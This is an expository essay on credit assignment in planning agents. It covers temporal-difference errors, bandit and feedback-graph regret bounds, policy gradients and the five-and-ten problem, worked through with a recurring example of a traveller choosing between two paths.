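# Credit assignment in agents that take one action at a time while simulating many possible worlds

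## Why one action and many simulations make credit hard to assign

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each action, belief or component of an agent contributed to an outcome, so that the agent changes the right one. It arises whenever people, animals or machines learn from results. A chess player reviews a lost game to find the move that lost it, and a rat that falls sick after eating two new foods has to learn which one to avoid. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, raised the problem under this name in 1961, and psychologists and neuroscientists later adopted the term.

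Before it acts, an agent that plans may simulate many courses of events, varying its assumptions about the world and the actions it could take. It then takes one action and observes one outcome. Credit is hard to assign because many beliefs, predictions and habits went into the choice, and the agent has only that one outcome to judge them all by.

### The basic terms

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can learn to act from rewards. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lays out the usual vocabulary. A *state* is the condition of the world at a given moment. When the agent takes an *action*, the state changes and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the immediate result was. The agent's *policy* is its rule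 for choosing an action in each situation. The *value* of a state or an action is the total future reward the agent expects from it. In many problems, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

A *world model* is the part of an agent that predicts what follows from a state and an action. An agent can learn values from experience without a world model, but it needs one to run a *simulated branch*, an imagined course of events that starts from an assumed state and action.

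A traveller crossing a valley comes to a fork. One path runs along the river, which she cannot see from the fork, and the other goes over a hill. She thinks the river path is dry with probability 0.6, which would make it worth 10 to her, and flooded with probability 0.4, which would make it worth 2, so its expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. The hill path is worth 5 whatever the water level. She takes the river path, finds it flooded, and gets 2.

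Her *prediction error* is the difference between the outcome she received and the outcome she expected, 2 − 6.8 = −4.8. When a task has many steps, an agent need not wait for the end to compute such an error. It can compare what it expected before a step with the reward from that step plus what it expects afterwards. This is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step, V(s) is the value of the state the agent just left, and V(s′) is the value of the state it just reached. The agent raises V(s) a little when δ is positive, which means that things went better than expected, and lowers it when δ is negative. The traveller's walk ends when she arrives, so V(s′) is zero and the formula gives −4.8 again.

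That number has only a size and a sign, and it is easy to misread. Suppose the traveller's beliefs are exactly right, and the path is dry on six days out of ten. She still never gets what she expected, because no single walk is worth 6.8. Her error is +3.2 on dry days and −4.8 on flooded days, and it averages to zero only over many days (0.6 × 3.2 − 0.4 × 4.8 = 0). So a bad surprise is not yet evidence that she needs to change anything.

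### Minsky's question

Minsky was writing about machines that play games and solve problems. A game of chess or checkers has a definite test of success, since the player wins or loses, but each result depends on a vast number of internal decisions. Pignatelli and colleagues restate the problem as how "to distribute the credit of success among the multitude of decisions involved".

One obvious approach is to divide the credit equally, so that each decision in a game of a million decisions gets a millionth. Minsky accepted that this works in special cases where the decisions are more or less independent, but he thought machines that learn this way could solve only easy problems. When decisions form a hierarchy, with some serving others, he thought learning by such tiny increments would take impossibly long. His example was Friedberg's system, which tried to learn to write 64-instruction programs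 for a very simple simulated computer. After each success, it made the individual instructions in the successful program more likely to appear again in the same positions. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought it failed because it credited instructions individually, when the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together.

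He favoured Allen Newell's remedy of breaking the task into subgoals, each with its own success or failure, so that a program could learn many things from one game. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a related method. For each move, it compared its direct evaluation of a position with the evaluation it reached by looking several moves ahead, and it learned from the sign of the difference. This difference closely resembles the temporal-difference error, except that the better-informed estimate came from simulated play.

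Minsky also saw that a machine that could predict the result of a proposed action could evaluate imaginary situations with the same mechanism it used for real ones. The predictor could learn too, by being rewarded whenever the actual outcome resembled the predicted one. Such a machine trains both its choices and its predictions on the same events, and a poor result may be the fault of either.

Pignatelli and colleagues compare how six later works paraphrase the question. They find broad agreement on an informal notion of credit as how much past actions mattered to an outcome. They find much less agreement on the mathematics, and no settled distinction between credit and other measures of an action's influence.

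### Which moment, and which part

*Temporal credit assignment* means deciding which of several earlier actions produced a later outcome. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, by Agogino and Tumer, gives the example of a player who has just won at checkers and cannot easily tell which moves helped most or which hurt her. Delay makes this harder. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a toy problem in which an agent makes several choices in a row and only the first determines whether it gets the reward. Because the later choices are closer in time to the reward, an agent that credits its most recent action will credit one that had no effect.

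*Structural credit assignment* means deciding which feature of the situation, or which internal component, produced an outcome. Its use varies slightly between fields. Agogino and Tumer apply it to teams, such as robot football players that share one final score, while Pignatelli and colleagues apply it to the individual parameters of a neural network. In each case, several parts act together and only their combined result is visible.

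The traveller may face both problems on the same walk. Suppose she passed a hut an hour before the fork and did not stop to ask about the water. She has to work out whether she made her mistake at the hut or at the fork, which is the temporal problem. She also has to work out whether the fault lay in her forecast, her footing or the way she weighs risks, which is the structural problem.

The distinction is useful but not fundamental, because one problem can be rewritten as the other. Agogino and Tumer do this by placing a small separate learner, called a node, at every state, where it only chooses the way out of that state. A sequence of moves by one agent then becomes a single joint move by a team of nodes. A node's contribution is the total reward minus what the total would have been had that node done nothing, where doing nothing ends the journey with no further reward. Suppose the agent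 makes two moves and collects a reward after each. Without the second node, the first reward remains, so the second node's contribution is the second reward. Without the first node, both rewards vanish, so its contribution is the sum of the two. The contributions add up to more than the agent received because this kind of credit measures how much reward depended on each choice, rather than dividing the reward between the choices.

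### Why a body does one thing at a time

The traveller's problem would be much easier if she could walk both paths and compare them. No body can do this, and in animals the restriction extends to how nerves connect to muscles. The British physiologist Charles Sherrington called this the principle of the "final common path" in 1906. In his account, a sensory nerve cell is a private path because it carries only impulses from its own receptor. The motor nerve cell, the last link before the muscle, is a public path. Impulses from the skin, joints, eyes and other limbs must all pass through it to move that muscle. Two reflexes that need the muscle for different purposes can therefore use it one after the other, but not at the same time.

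Sherrington showed this in dogs with a severed spinal cord. Stimulating the skin of the shoulder made the hind leg scratch at about four beats a second. A harmful stimulus to the foot of that leg made the leg bend and stay bent. Both reflexes act on the same flexor muscle of the hip. When he stimulated the foot during a bout of scratching, the scratching stopped and the leg bent, even though he was still stimulating the shoulder. When he stopped stimulating the foot, the scratching resumed. He saw no mixture of the two movements, which would have neither scratched the skin nor withdrawn the foot properly.

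Reflexes that produce the same movement combine. Two stimuli on the shoulder, each too weak to have any effect alone, triggered an ordinary scratch when they came together. An observer who saw only the leg could not have told which stimulus to credit, and the same is true of any action that results from many influences.

Measurements of whole people also show convergence. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In their simplest case, an expert typist types about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, the rate counts only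 differences in behaviour that change the outcome of the task. For a typist, that includes which key they press but not how hard they press it.

Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye take in about 1.6 gigabits per second. They put the ratio of sensory input to behaviour at roughly a hundred million to one.

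The ratio compares somewhat different quantities, since the figure for the eye is a capacity and the figure for behaviour is what people achieve in a task. The behavioural figure also varies by task. The paper's table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. These differences have little effect on a factor of a hundred million, but they do limit what one can conclude from it. The ratio shows how little of what comes in appears in behaviour, and it does not measure how much a person can imagine before acting.

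Zheng and Meister explain the slowness partly by evolution. The first nervous systems probably steered small sea creatures towards food. Such a creature is in one place, senses only that place and has to settle on one movement. They suggest that human thought inherited this limit of doing one thing at a time, and they point out that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. This claim goes much further than Sherrington's. He showed that a muscle cannot serve two opposed reflexes at once, which leaves open whether a brain can follow two trains of thought at once. Neuroscientists still dispute whether brains ever simulate in parallel.

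Being limited to one action at a time is enough to create the credit problem. Whether a planner imagines ten branches in turn or all together, it ends up with ten predictions and one outcome. A person who walks and talks at the same time is still taking one combined action, and she cannot also find out what would have happened had she walked in silence.

### A search inside a controller

*Selection vs Control* (2019), an essay by the agent theory researcher Abram Demski, distinguishes two processes that people call optimisation, and its terms fit the two halves of such a planner. A *selection* process tries many options, scores each one, and returns the best. A program that tests thousands of settings for a neural network works like this, and a bad try wastes only computing time. A *control* process follows a single path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which gets sensor readings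 along the way but cannot fly the route twice. Each adjustment affects the result and changes which adjustments remain possible.

Selection gives the rejected options scores, so anyone can judge how well the process did by comparing them with the winner. A control process follows one path to one result, so judging it requires claims about what would have happened otherwise.

Powerful controllers usually have a search inside them. From the outside, a chess program is a controller because it plays each game one move at a time and can't take moves back. Inside, it performs selection by examining a great many moves and scoring each one. Demski calls this the best known way to build a very powerful controller. But the inner search scores options against the agent's world model and can do no better than that model allows, while the agent's success depends on what happens in the world. If the model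 is wrong, even a search that works perfectly may recommend a disastrous action.

He admits that he has no formal definition of the distinction, and by the end of the essay he half suspects that he has described two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. That doubt matters little for a planner, which can be analysed both ways. Its choice can look excellent in its simulations and turn out badly in the real world, and the credit problem starts with that mismatch.

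*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) gives a more step-by-step account of the inner search. It argues that a system that obeys only quantum rules, with no classical parts, could not deliberate, because deliberation requires copying and quantum mechanics forbids copying unknown states. In the paper's account of deliberation, the agent forms a representation of the world and copies it once for each action it might take. In each copy, it models itself taking that action and gives every possible result a probability and a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that result. It multiplies each result's probability by its utility, adds up the products for each action, and carries out the action with the highest total.

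Their example is a choice between walking to campus and taking the bus. If the chance of rain is 0.8, a wet walk is worth −5 and a dry one is worth +5, walking has an expected value of −3, so the bus is the better choice if its expected value is higher. They grant that people seldom calculate like this. They also observe, more importantly for credit assignment, that uncertainty increases the number of copies, because the agent has to model walking in the rain and walking in the dry separately.

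The traveller has two paths to choose from and the river has two possible conditions, so she simulates four branches. Her actual walk can match at most one of them, and it may match none if something happens that her world model left out.

### What the traveller might blame

She has walked the river path and got 2, and she wants to do better next time. What should she change?

Perhaps neither her forecast nor her decision needs correcting. She gave a flood a 0.4 chance, and the unlucky case may simply have come up, in which case the state of the world explains the outcome.

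The simulation may instead have been at fault. She may have overestimated the chance of a dry path at 0.6, or misjudged how pleasant the path is when dry. Even a large error in her estimate of the chance may not make her choice wrong, because the river walk is better on average whenever the true chance is above 0.375. If it is 0.5, the river walk is worth 6 on average and beats the hill. If it is 0.3, the river walk is worth only 4.4, and she should have climbed the hill.

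The error may also have been in execution. The path may have been dry, but she missed a turning and spent an hour in the reeds. A good forecast would then have led to a good decision that she carried out badly. None of her simulated branches included the possibility that she would stray from the route she chose.

The choice rule is the last thing that could be at fault. She chose the path with the highest average. Someone with the same beliefs who cared most about avoiding a bad day would have compared the worst cases, 2 on the river path and 5 on the hill, and taken the hill path. If she now regrets her decision, she may be regretting the rule she used.

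All of these accounts fit a reward of 2, and several may be true at once. Other observations can help to separate them. Water over the path, for instance, is evidence against a missed turning, though it does not show whether 0.6 was a reasonable forecast. She also does not know how the hill would have gone that day, because she did not take it. The possible remedies also differ. She could leave everything alone, lower the 0.6, watch the turnings more carefully, or take fewer risks. A wrong remedy can go uncorrected. If she missed a turning on a dry path but blames her forecast, she may take the hill from then on and get no further evidence about the river.

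## What is lost when only one outcome is observed

The traveller got 2 from the flooded river path. She believes the hill would have given her 5, so she estimates that she lost 3 by choosing the river, but she cannot check that figure. Statisticians call the results that each available action would have produced *potential outcomes*, following a framework that Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s. The effect of choosing one action over another is the difference between two potential outcomes, but only one of the two ever happens. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

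Averaging solves part of the problem. If the traveller tosses a coin each morning to choose her path, her river mornings and her hill mornings will be alike on average, and the difference between her average results estimates the average effect of the choice. She still never learns what would have happened on a particular morning if she had taken the other path. Researchers in online learning, the study of agents that choose repeatedly and learn from the results, have worked out how much worse agents do without this information.

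### The price of missing outcomes

Mannor and Shamir (2011), in *From Bandits to Experts*, describe the usual set-up. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of K actions, and every action has a reward between 0 and 1 for that round. The agent's *regret* is the total reward of the best single action in hindsight minus the agent's own total:

R = maxᵢ Σₜ gᵢ(t) − Σₜ g_{iₜ}(t)

Here gᵢ(t) is what action i would earn in round t, and iₜ is the executed action. The theory assumes nothing about where the rewards come from, so an adversary who knows the agent's method may set them.

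Suppose the traveller crosses the valley ten times and the river path is dry on six of those days. Taking the river every time would have earned 68, and taking the hill every time would have earned 50. If she took the river on three dry days and two flooded ones, and the hill on the other five, she earned 34 + 25 = 59, so her regret is 68 - 59 = 9. Guessing right every morning would have earned 80, but regret isn't measured against that total because no learning method could match it when the weather may follow any pattern. She can't compute her regret because she never saw the river on the days she took the hill.

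The lowest regret an agent can achieve depends on what it observes after acting. With full-information feedback it learns what every action would have earned, while with bandit feedback, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, it learns only what the executed action earned. Mannor and Shamir give web advertising as an example of bandit feedback, since the advertiser sees whether a visitor clicked the displayed advert but not whether that visitor would have clicked a different one.

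Ignoring constant factors, the best achievable regret is √(T ln K) with full information and √(TK) with bandit feedback, as Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2013) report in a second paper called *From Bandits to Experts*. With K = 100 actions and T = 10,000 rounds, the regret is about 215 with full information and 1,000 with bandit feedback, or roughly 0.02 and 0.1 per round. To bring the average down to 0.01 per round, an agent needs about 46,000 rounds with full information and a million with bandit feedback.

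The difference widens as the number of actions grows. With 10,000 actions instead of 100, the full-information figure rises only from 215 to about 303, because the agent learns every action's score in each round. The bandit figure rises to 10,000, the number of rounds, so the formula no longer gives any guarantee. An agent that can imagine thousands of plans but try only one at a time is in the bandit case unless it can learn about the plans it did not try.

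### Scoring the actions that the agent did not take

A standard method for full-information feedback is Hedge. It keeps a running score for each action and chooses actions at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. An agent with bandit feedback can't fill in most of these scores. The algorithm Exp3 gets round this by running Hedge on estimates. If pᵢ is the probability with which the agent chose action i, the estimate of that action's reward is:

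ĝᵢ = gᵢ / pᵢ if the agent executed action i, and 0 otherwise

This is the *importance-weighted* estimate. It seems unfair to give every untaken action a zero, but the division makes up for it. The agent executes action i with probability pᵢ and then records gᵢ/pᵢ. With probability 1 − pᵢ it does something else and records 0. The average is

pᵢ × gᵢ/pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = gᵢ

so the estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average. Suppose the traveller tosses a fair coin on a dry day, when the river path is worth 10. If the coin sends her to the river she records 20 for it, and if it sends her to the hill she records 0 for it. The average is 10, the true value. She needed no world model for this, only the probabilities of her own coin.

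Dividing each observed reward by the probability of the action that earned it can correct for the missing outcomes only if the agent chooses partly at random. An agent that always executes the action its simulations rank first gives every other action a probability of zero, so the division cannot recover what those actions would have earned.

The price of the method is noise. The average of the squared estimate is pᵢ × (gᵢ/pᵢ)² = gᵢ²/pᵢ, so its variance is

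gᵢ²/pᵢ − gᵢ² = gᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ

If the agent takes an action with probability 0.01 and the action earns 1, the variance of the estimate is 99. The estimate is 100 about once in a hundred rounds and 0 otherwise, although the true value is always 1. If the agent keeps the same probabilities, it needs 9,900 rounds to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.1.

Alon and colleagues prove a bound that connects this noise to regret. They work with losses, which are one minus the reward, and show that a variant of Exp3 keeps its regret below

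ln K / η + (η/2) Σₜ E[Qₜ], where Qₜ = Σᵢ pᵢ/qᵢ

The number η sets how fast the agent changes its probabilities, E[Qₜ] is the average value of Qₜ, and qᵢ is the probability that the agent observes the outcome of action i, whether or not it executes that action. Each 1/qᵢ is the largest possible average square of an estimate, and Qₜ weights these squares by how often the agent chooses each action. With full information, every qᵢ is 1, so Qₜ is 1. With bandit feedback, the agent observes only the outcome of the action it executes, so qᵢ equals pᵢ, each action contributes 1, and Qₜ is K. With the best η, the bound is √(2QT ln K). For 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 303 with full information and 3,035 with bandit feedback. The bandit figure exceeds 1,000 partly because the bound for Exp3 includes an extra logarithmic factor that a later algorithm, INF, avoids.

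### Actions that reveal other outcomes

Many real problems fall between full-information and bandit feedback. Mannor and Shamir point out that someone who clicks an advert for one holiday in Hawaii would probably have clicked one for a similar holiday. They represent such knowledge as a *feedback graph*. Each action is a point, and an arrow from action i to action j means that executing i also gives a good enough estimate of what j would have earned. Full-information feedback corresponds to a graph with every possible arrow, and bandit feedback to a graph with none.

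Regret then depends on the graph's *independence number* α, the size of the largest set of actions with no arrow between any two of them. Suppose 100 actions fall into ten groups of ten, and executing any action reveals the outcomes of its whole group. One action from each group makes a set of ten with no arrows between them, and any eleventh action would share a group with one of them, so α is 10. The quantity Q is also 10, because an agent observes a given action whenever it picks anything from that action's group, which makes the ten terms pᵢ/qᵢ within each group add up to 1. The guarantee for Exp3 falls from 3,035 to about 960.

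Mannor and Shamir proved that when all the arrows run both ways, Q never exceeds α and the best regret is of order √(αT), up to logarithmic factors. Alon and colleagues extended the result to one-way arrows, using a method that requires the agent to know the graph before each choice. They also considered arrows that appear at random. If executing one action reveals each of the others with probability 0.1, an agent with 100 actions gets almost exactly the same guarantee as it does with the ten groups.

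Over short periods, the regret an agent can achieve depends on more than the independence number. Kocák and Carpentier (2023), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, point out that Mannor and Shamir's proof that no method can beat √(αT) requires at least 374α³ rounds. For α = 10, that is 374,000 rounds. In shorter runs, an agent can sometimes do better by executing an action for what it reveals. Suppose one of the 100 actions reveals all the others, while each of those reveals only itself. The independence number is 99, so √(αT) is about 995 over 10,000 rounds. Kocák and Carpentier show that an agent can achieve regret of order T^(2/3), or about 464, by using the informative action to explore, even if it earns little. For the traveller, stopping at the hut to ask about the water would be such an action.

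### A graph that the agent cannot see

To divide by the right number, an agent needs to know how likely it was to observe each outcome, which depends on which other actions would have revealed it. Often the agent does not know this. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2016) gives the example of an online seller who names a price to each buyer. After a sale, the seller knows that the buyer would also have paid any lower price. But to draw the full graph, which shows what every other price would have revealed, the seller would have to know the most this buyer was willing to pay.

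Cohen and colleagues prove that side information can be worthless if the graph stays hidden and an adversary controls both the rewards and the arrows. Regret is again of order √(TK), even when the agent sees nearly everything in every round. In their construction, each action earns 1 or 0. All but one succeed half the time, and a secretly chosen best action succeeds slightly more often (51.25% of the time with 100 actions and 10,000 rounds). The agent sees the outcome of each untaken action 97.5% of the time. The other 2.5% contains equal numbers of successes and failures for the ordinary actions, but only successes for the best one. Among the outcomes the agent sees without taking the action, the best one therefore succeeds exactly half the time, like the others, so the agent can find it only by executing it.

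The damage arises because an action's outcome is linked to whether the agent sees it. When rewards are drawn from fixed probabilities and the graph's arrows do not depend on the rewards drawn, Cohen and colleagues' method achieves regret of order √(αT), up to logarithmic factors, without ever seeing the whole graph. The traveller would face the harder case if she relied on other walkers for news of the river, and a few of those who found it dry went home another way without telling her.

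### Treating a world model as a feedback graph

A planner can also get side information from its world model. After finding the path flooded, the traveller can run her model again to infer what reward the hill would have given her. Each such inference can be read as an arrow in a feedback graph. If the model correctly inferred the outcome of every action not taken, the graph would have all its arrows, and the regret of an agent with 100 actions and 10,000 rounds would fall from order 1,000 to order 215. This is an interpretation, since Mannor and Shamir had adverts, sensors and radio channels in mind. They also require each inferred reward to be right on average, and rewards inferred from a world model may not meet that requirement.

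Random error does limited harm. *Online learning with noisy side observations* (Kocák, Neu and Valko, 2016) gives each arrow a weight s between 0 and 1, so that the agent sees s times the true loss plus 1 − s times noise that averages zero. It replaces the independence number with an *effective independence number*. To compute this, one discards every arrow with a weight below a threshold, divides the independence number of the remaining graph by the square of the threshold, and picks the threshold that gives the smallest result. If each of 100 actions reveals all the others with weight 0.5, the result is 1/0.5² = 4, so the agent does roughly as well as if it had only four actions. If the weight is 0.1, the result is 100 and the guarantee is no better than with bandit feedback.

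Errors that are always in the same direction are worse because they do not cancel. Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi (2026) needed to handle such errors when setting prices for a buyer and a seller in *Breaking the T^(3/4) Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs*. They assume that the rewards come from fixed distributions and that no inferred reward is wrong by more than ε. Their guarantee is then of order √(αT) + εT, ignoring logarithmic factors.

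The second term grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If a model infers all 100 outcomes, each to within 0.05, the two terms are 100 and 500 over 10,000 rounds, a total below the 1,000 for an agent with bandit feedback and no model. Over a million rounds they are 1,000 and 50,000, against 10,000 without a model. So a model that helps at first can eventually leave the agent with a worse guarantee than having no model. These figures are upper bounds, and an agent that detected the errors and stopped using its model might do better.

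A biased model can still be useful if the agent compares the model's predictions with what happens. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, study agents that have a prediction for each real reward and a stock of predictions made beforehand. Their method averages the real rewards for an action and uses the predictions only to correct that average for luck. If the predictions for the rounds in which the agent took the action were higher than those in the stock, the agent probably met unusually good conditions, so the method lowers the average. A constant bias in the predictions cancels out because it affects both sets equally.

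The benefit depends on how strongly predictions correlate with rewards. With a large stock of predictions and a correlation of 0.8, the correction removes about 64% of the variance in the estimated reward. Ji and colleagues prove that the method reduces regret when predictions and rewards jointly follow a normal distribution, however large the bias. The agent still has to execute an action to learn its value, but it learns more from each execution.

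### Why predictions are easier to correct than actions

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues that an agent needs a gradient to learn, meaning a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. A predictor gets one from each outcome, because it can move its forecast towards what happened. The traveller gave a dry path a probability of 0.6 and found a flood, so a lower probability would have been better that day. She can also score forecasts she did not make. If the penalty is the squared error, her forecast of 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.36, and a forecast of 0.3 would have got 0.09. In online learning, this is called full-information feedback.

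She gets no such help with her action. She may not know which of her earlier actions led to the reward. Even if she does, she can't tell from a reward of 2 whether the action was good or bad, because she doesn't know what the alternatives would have earned. Demski calls this difference the *gradient gap*.

Demski describes a two-stage solution. The agent first learns to predict how much reward lies ahead, then uses those predictions to judge its actions. Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning do this. The critic learns to estimate value, and the actor makes an action more likely if the estimate rises after the agent takes it. Demski finds this unsatisfying because it needs two separate learning processes, and the predictive one must be protected from the one that pursues reward. He points to the bucket brigade, an early scheme in which the rules of a program passed credit to other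 rules that were useful to them. Parasitic rules accumulated credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves.

He gives evolution as a counterexample to his own claim, since it improves behaviour directly, using how well each genome reproduces as its gradient. But an animal can't learn that way within its lifetime, because the method works by letting some animals die.

Policy-gradient methods seem to do without the first stage. The basic version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent keeps a policy π that gives each action a probability, and after each reward it adjusts the policy in the direction

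reward × ∇ ln π(executed action)

where ∇ ln π is the change to the policy's settings that most increases the logarithm of that action's probability. The average of this expression is Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ ln π(a), where r(a) is the average reward of action a. Because π(a) ∇ ln π(a) equals ∇π(a), the sum is exactly the gradient of the expected reward. The agent moves in the right direction on average without knowing what any other action would have earned.

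Suppose the traveller takes the river path with probability p. Her expected reward is 6.8p + 5(1 − p), which has a slope of 1.8 in p, so she should take the river more often. When p is 0.5, she can estimate this slope from a single river walk by dividing the reward by 0.5, which gives +20 on a dry day and +4 on a flooded one. A hill walk gives −5/0.5 = −10. The average estimate is 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = 1.8, which matches the true slope. These are the importance-weighted estimates again, with the hill's estimate subtracted from the river's.

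The update from a single walk is a poor estimate of the slope. Every hill walk makes her more likely to choose the hill, which is the wrong direction, and a flooded river walk makes her more likely to choose the river, even though the hill would have been better that day. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 13, seven times the slope. She would need about 210 walks at the same probabilities for the true slope to be two standard errors above zero. Subtracting a fixed number from every reward leaves the average slope unchanged and can reduce the noise. If she subtracts 5.9, her average reward at p = 0.5, the standard deviation falls to about 5.5. The 5.9 is a simple prediction of her reward, so learning to predict still makes learning to act easier. Methods that assign credit in hindsight reduce the noise further.

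When rewards arrive late, a policy-gradient method can credit each reward to all the actions that came before it. Irrelevant actions receive credit too, which adds still more noise, but their share averages out over many trials.

Demski accepts that this reply weakens his claim, but he answers that errors cancel only if the agent faces the same situation repeatedly, which may not happen in real life within a useful length of time. He adds that many so-called model-free methods learn in environments that a computer can simulate and restart at will, so they still depend on a good model. He is also unsure which assumptions the policy-gradient theorem needs.

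The calculation above supports part of his rejoinder. The estimate is unbiased even for a single walk, but one walk gives almost no information, so the method needs repetition to be useful. The repetition may not have to be exact, since a policy that responds in the same way to many similar situations can average over all of them. Regret bounds also need repetition. They compare the agent with the best single action over T rounds of the same choice, so they give no guarantee to someone who crosses the valley once.

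The correction that Demski describes also covers less than a planner needs. The flood corrects the traveller's forecast for the river path, but her choice depended just as much on her belief that the hill is worth 5. Nothing she saw by the river tests that belief unless she assumes some relation between the two paths.

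## What an agent must assume about actions it does not take

Before the traveller chose the river, she also simulated a walk over the hill and put its value at 5. If her choice followed from her beliefs and her rule of taking the path with the highest average, then with those beliefs she was always going to take the river. When she simulated the hill walk, she therefore supposed something false about herself, namely that she would take the hill. Every planner does this for each action it considers and rejects, and again when it later estimates what a rejected action would have earned. Whether the false supposition does any harm depends on how the agent reasons from it.

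### Choice as a mechanical process

Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, argues that choice is compatible with a fully deterministic world. Tom Clark's 2006 review quotes his definition of choosing as examining statements about what would be the case if one took this or that action, then selecting an action according to one's preferences among the results. Some people object that no choice took place because the outcome was already fixed. Drescher replies that one might as well say a motor exerted no force because its motion was already fixed.

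Drescher's 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, describes a virtual world whose program fixes everything that will happen in it. An agent in this world stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would send it over the edge, and it moves right because it prefers the fruit. The program never allowed any other result, but Drescher argues that "inalterability does not imply futility". The agent's reasoning about the cliff helped to produce the move, and an agent that skipped such reasoning because the future is fixed would do worse.

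The agent's prediction that there is a cliff on the left is useful because it keeps the agent away, but this also means the agent never finds out whether the prediction is correct. The agent would behave the same way if it wrongly predicted a cliff where there was actually a larger pile of fruit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Possibility and Could-ness* points out that a planning program has to label its basic actions as reachable, since otherwise it would have nothing to search. This label is part of the algorithm and implies nothing about physics, so the program needs no theory of free will to plan.

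It is harder to say what makes a statement about an untaken action true. In a deterministic world, a different choice today seems to require either a broken law of nature or a different past. Gallow notes in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that standard theories must therefore deny one of two seemingly obvious claims about what would have happened had you chosen differently: that no law would have been broken, and that the universe would still have begun the same way. Gallow proposes a theory that keeps both. Drescher calls the relation between an action and its supposed results "would be-if". He doubts that existing formal accounts of it are the right ones for making choices, and his talk offers no formal alternative.

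### Taking 5 dollars instead of 10

A program that uses ordinary logical implication for this relation can make serious errors. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent's next action is a fact about the world, and the agent may be able to prove that fact in advance.

In their *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. The agent is a program A, and the world is a program U that pays out whatever A takes. Each program can refer to the other's source code. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

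(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. If it finds none, it takes the 10.

The arrow is the "if … then" of formal logic, which is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. A conditional with a false first part is therefore always true, however absurd the second part is. On a day when the traveller took the river, the statement "if she took the hill, she found gold there" is true, or what logicians call *vacuously true*.

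The agent may unexpectedly find a proof in favour of the 5. The following argument shows how, where P is the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof and that the agent's search reaches it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
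5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this too, because the reasoning uses only the two source codes.
6. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", □(□P → P) → □P.
7. So P has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the 5.

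Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent can also prove "if A = 10 then U = 10", which follows directly from the code of U. The two conditionals can both be true because A is not 10. The agent's mistake is to predict what taking the 10 would yield by using a conditional that is true only because the agent will not take it. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof like this a *spurious proof*.

They admit that they cheated slightly by having the agent take the 10 by default and the 5 only if it finds a proof. An agent that accepts a proof in favour of either bill, and looks for short proofs first, takes the 10 because the proof in favour of the 10 is short. But if a programmer replaces U with a program that pays the same amounts and is harder to analyse, the spurious proof in favour of the 5 may be the shortest.

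The problem remains when the agent uses probabilities. An agent normally estimates how likely an action A is to lead to a result B with the conditional probability P(B and A)/P(A). If it is certain that it will not take the action, this is 0/0, which is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the ratio defined, but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It predicts that going right would be a disaster because its circuits would be damaged, and it keeps going left for that reason alone.

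People asked to imagine taking the 5 may also think something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind". This is harmless because it counts against the worse option.

Another repair is to weaken the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three assumptions that together yield Löb's theorem for agents that can reason about their own reasoning: the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it holds those beliefs, and believes every theorem of its logic. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief make these assumptions, so the paper proposes two logics that avoid the theorem. Such a logic could block the spurious proof, but the agent would still have to work out what it would get by taking the 10.

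### Why experience leaves the error in place

Suppose the agent faces the same choice 1,000 times. Each time it expects 5 dollars, takes the 5 and gets 5, so its prediction error is always zero and it has nothing to learn from. It ends up with 5,000 dollars less than if it had taken the 10 every time.

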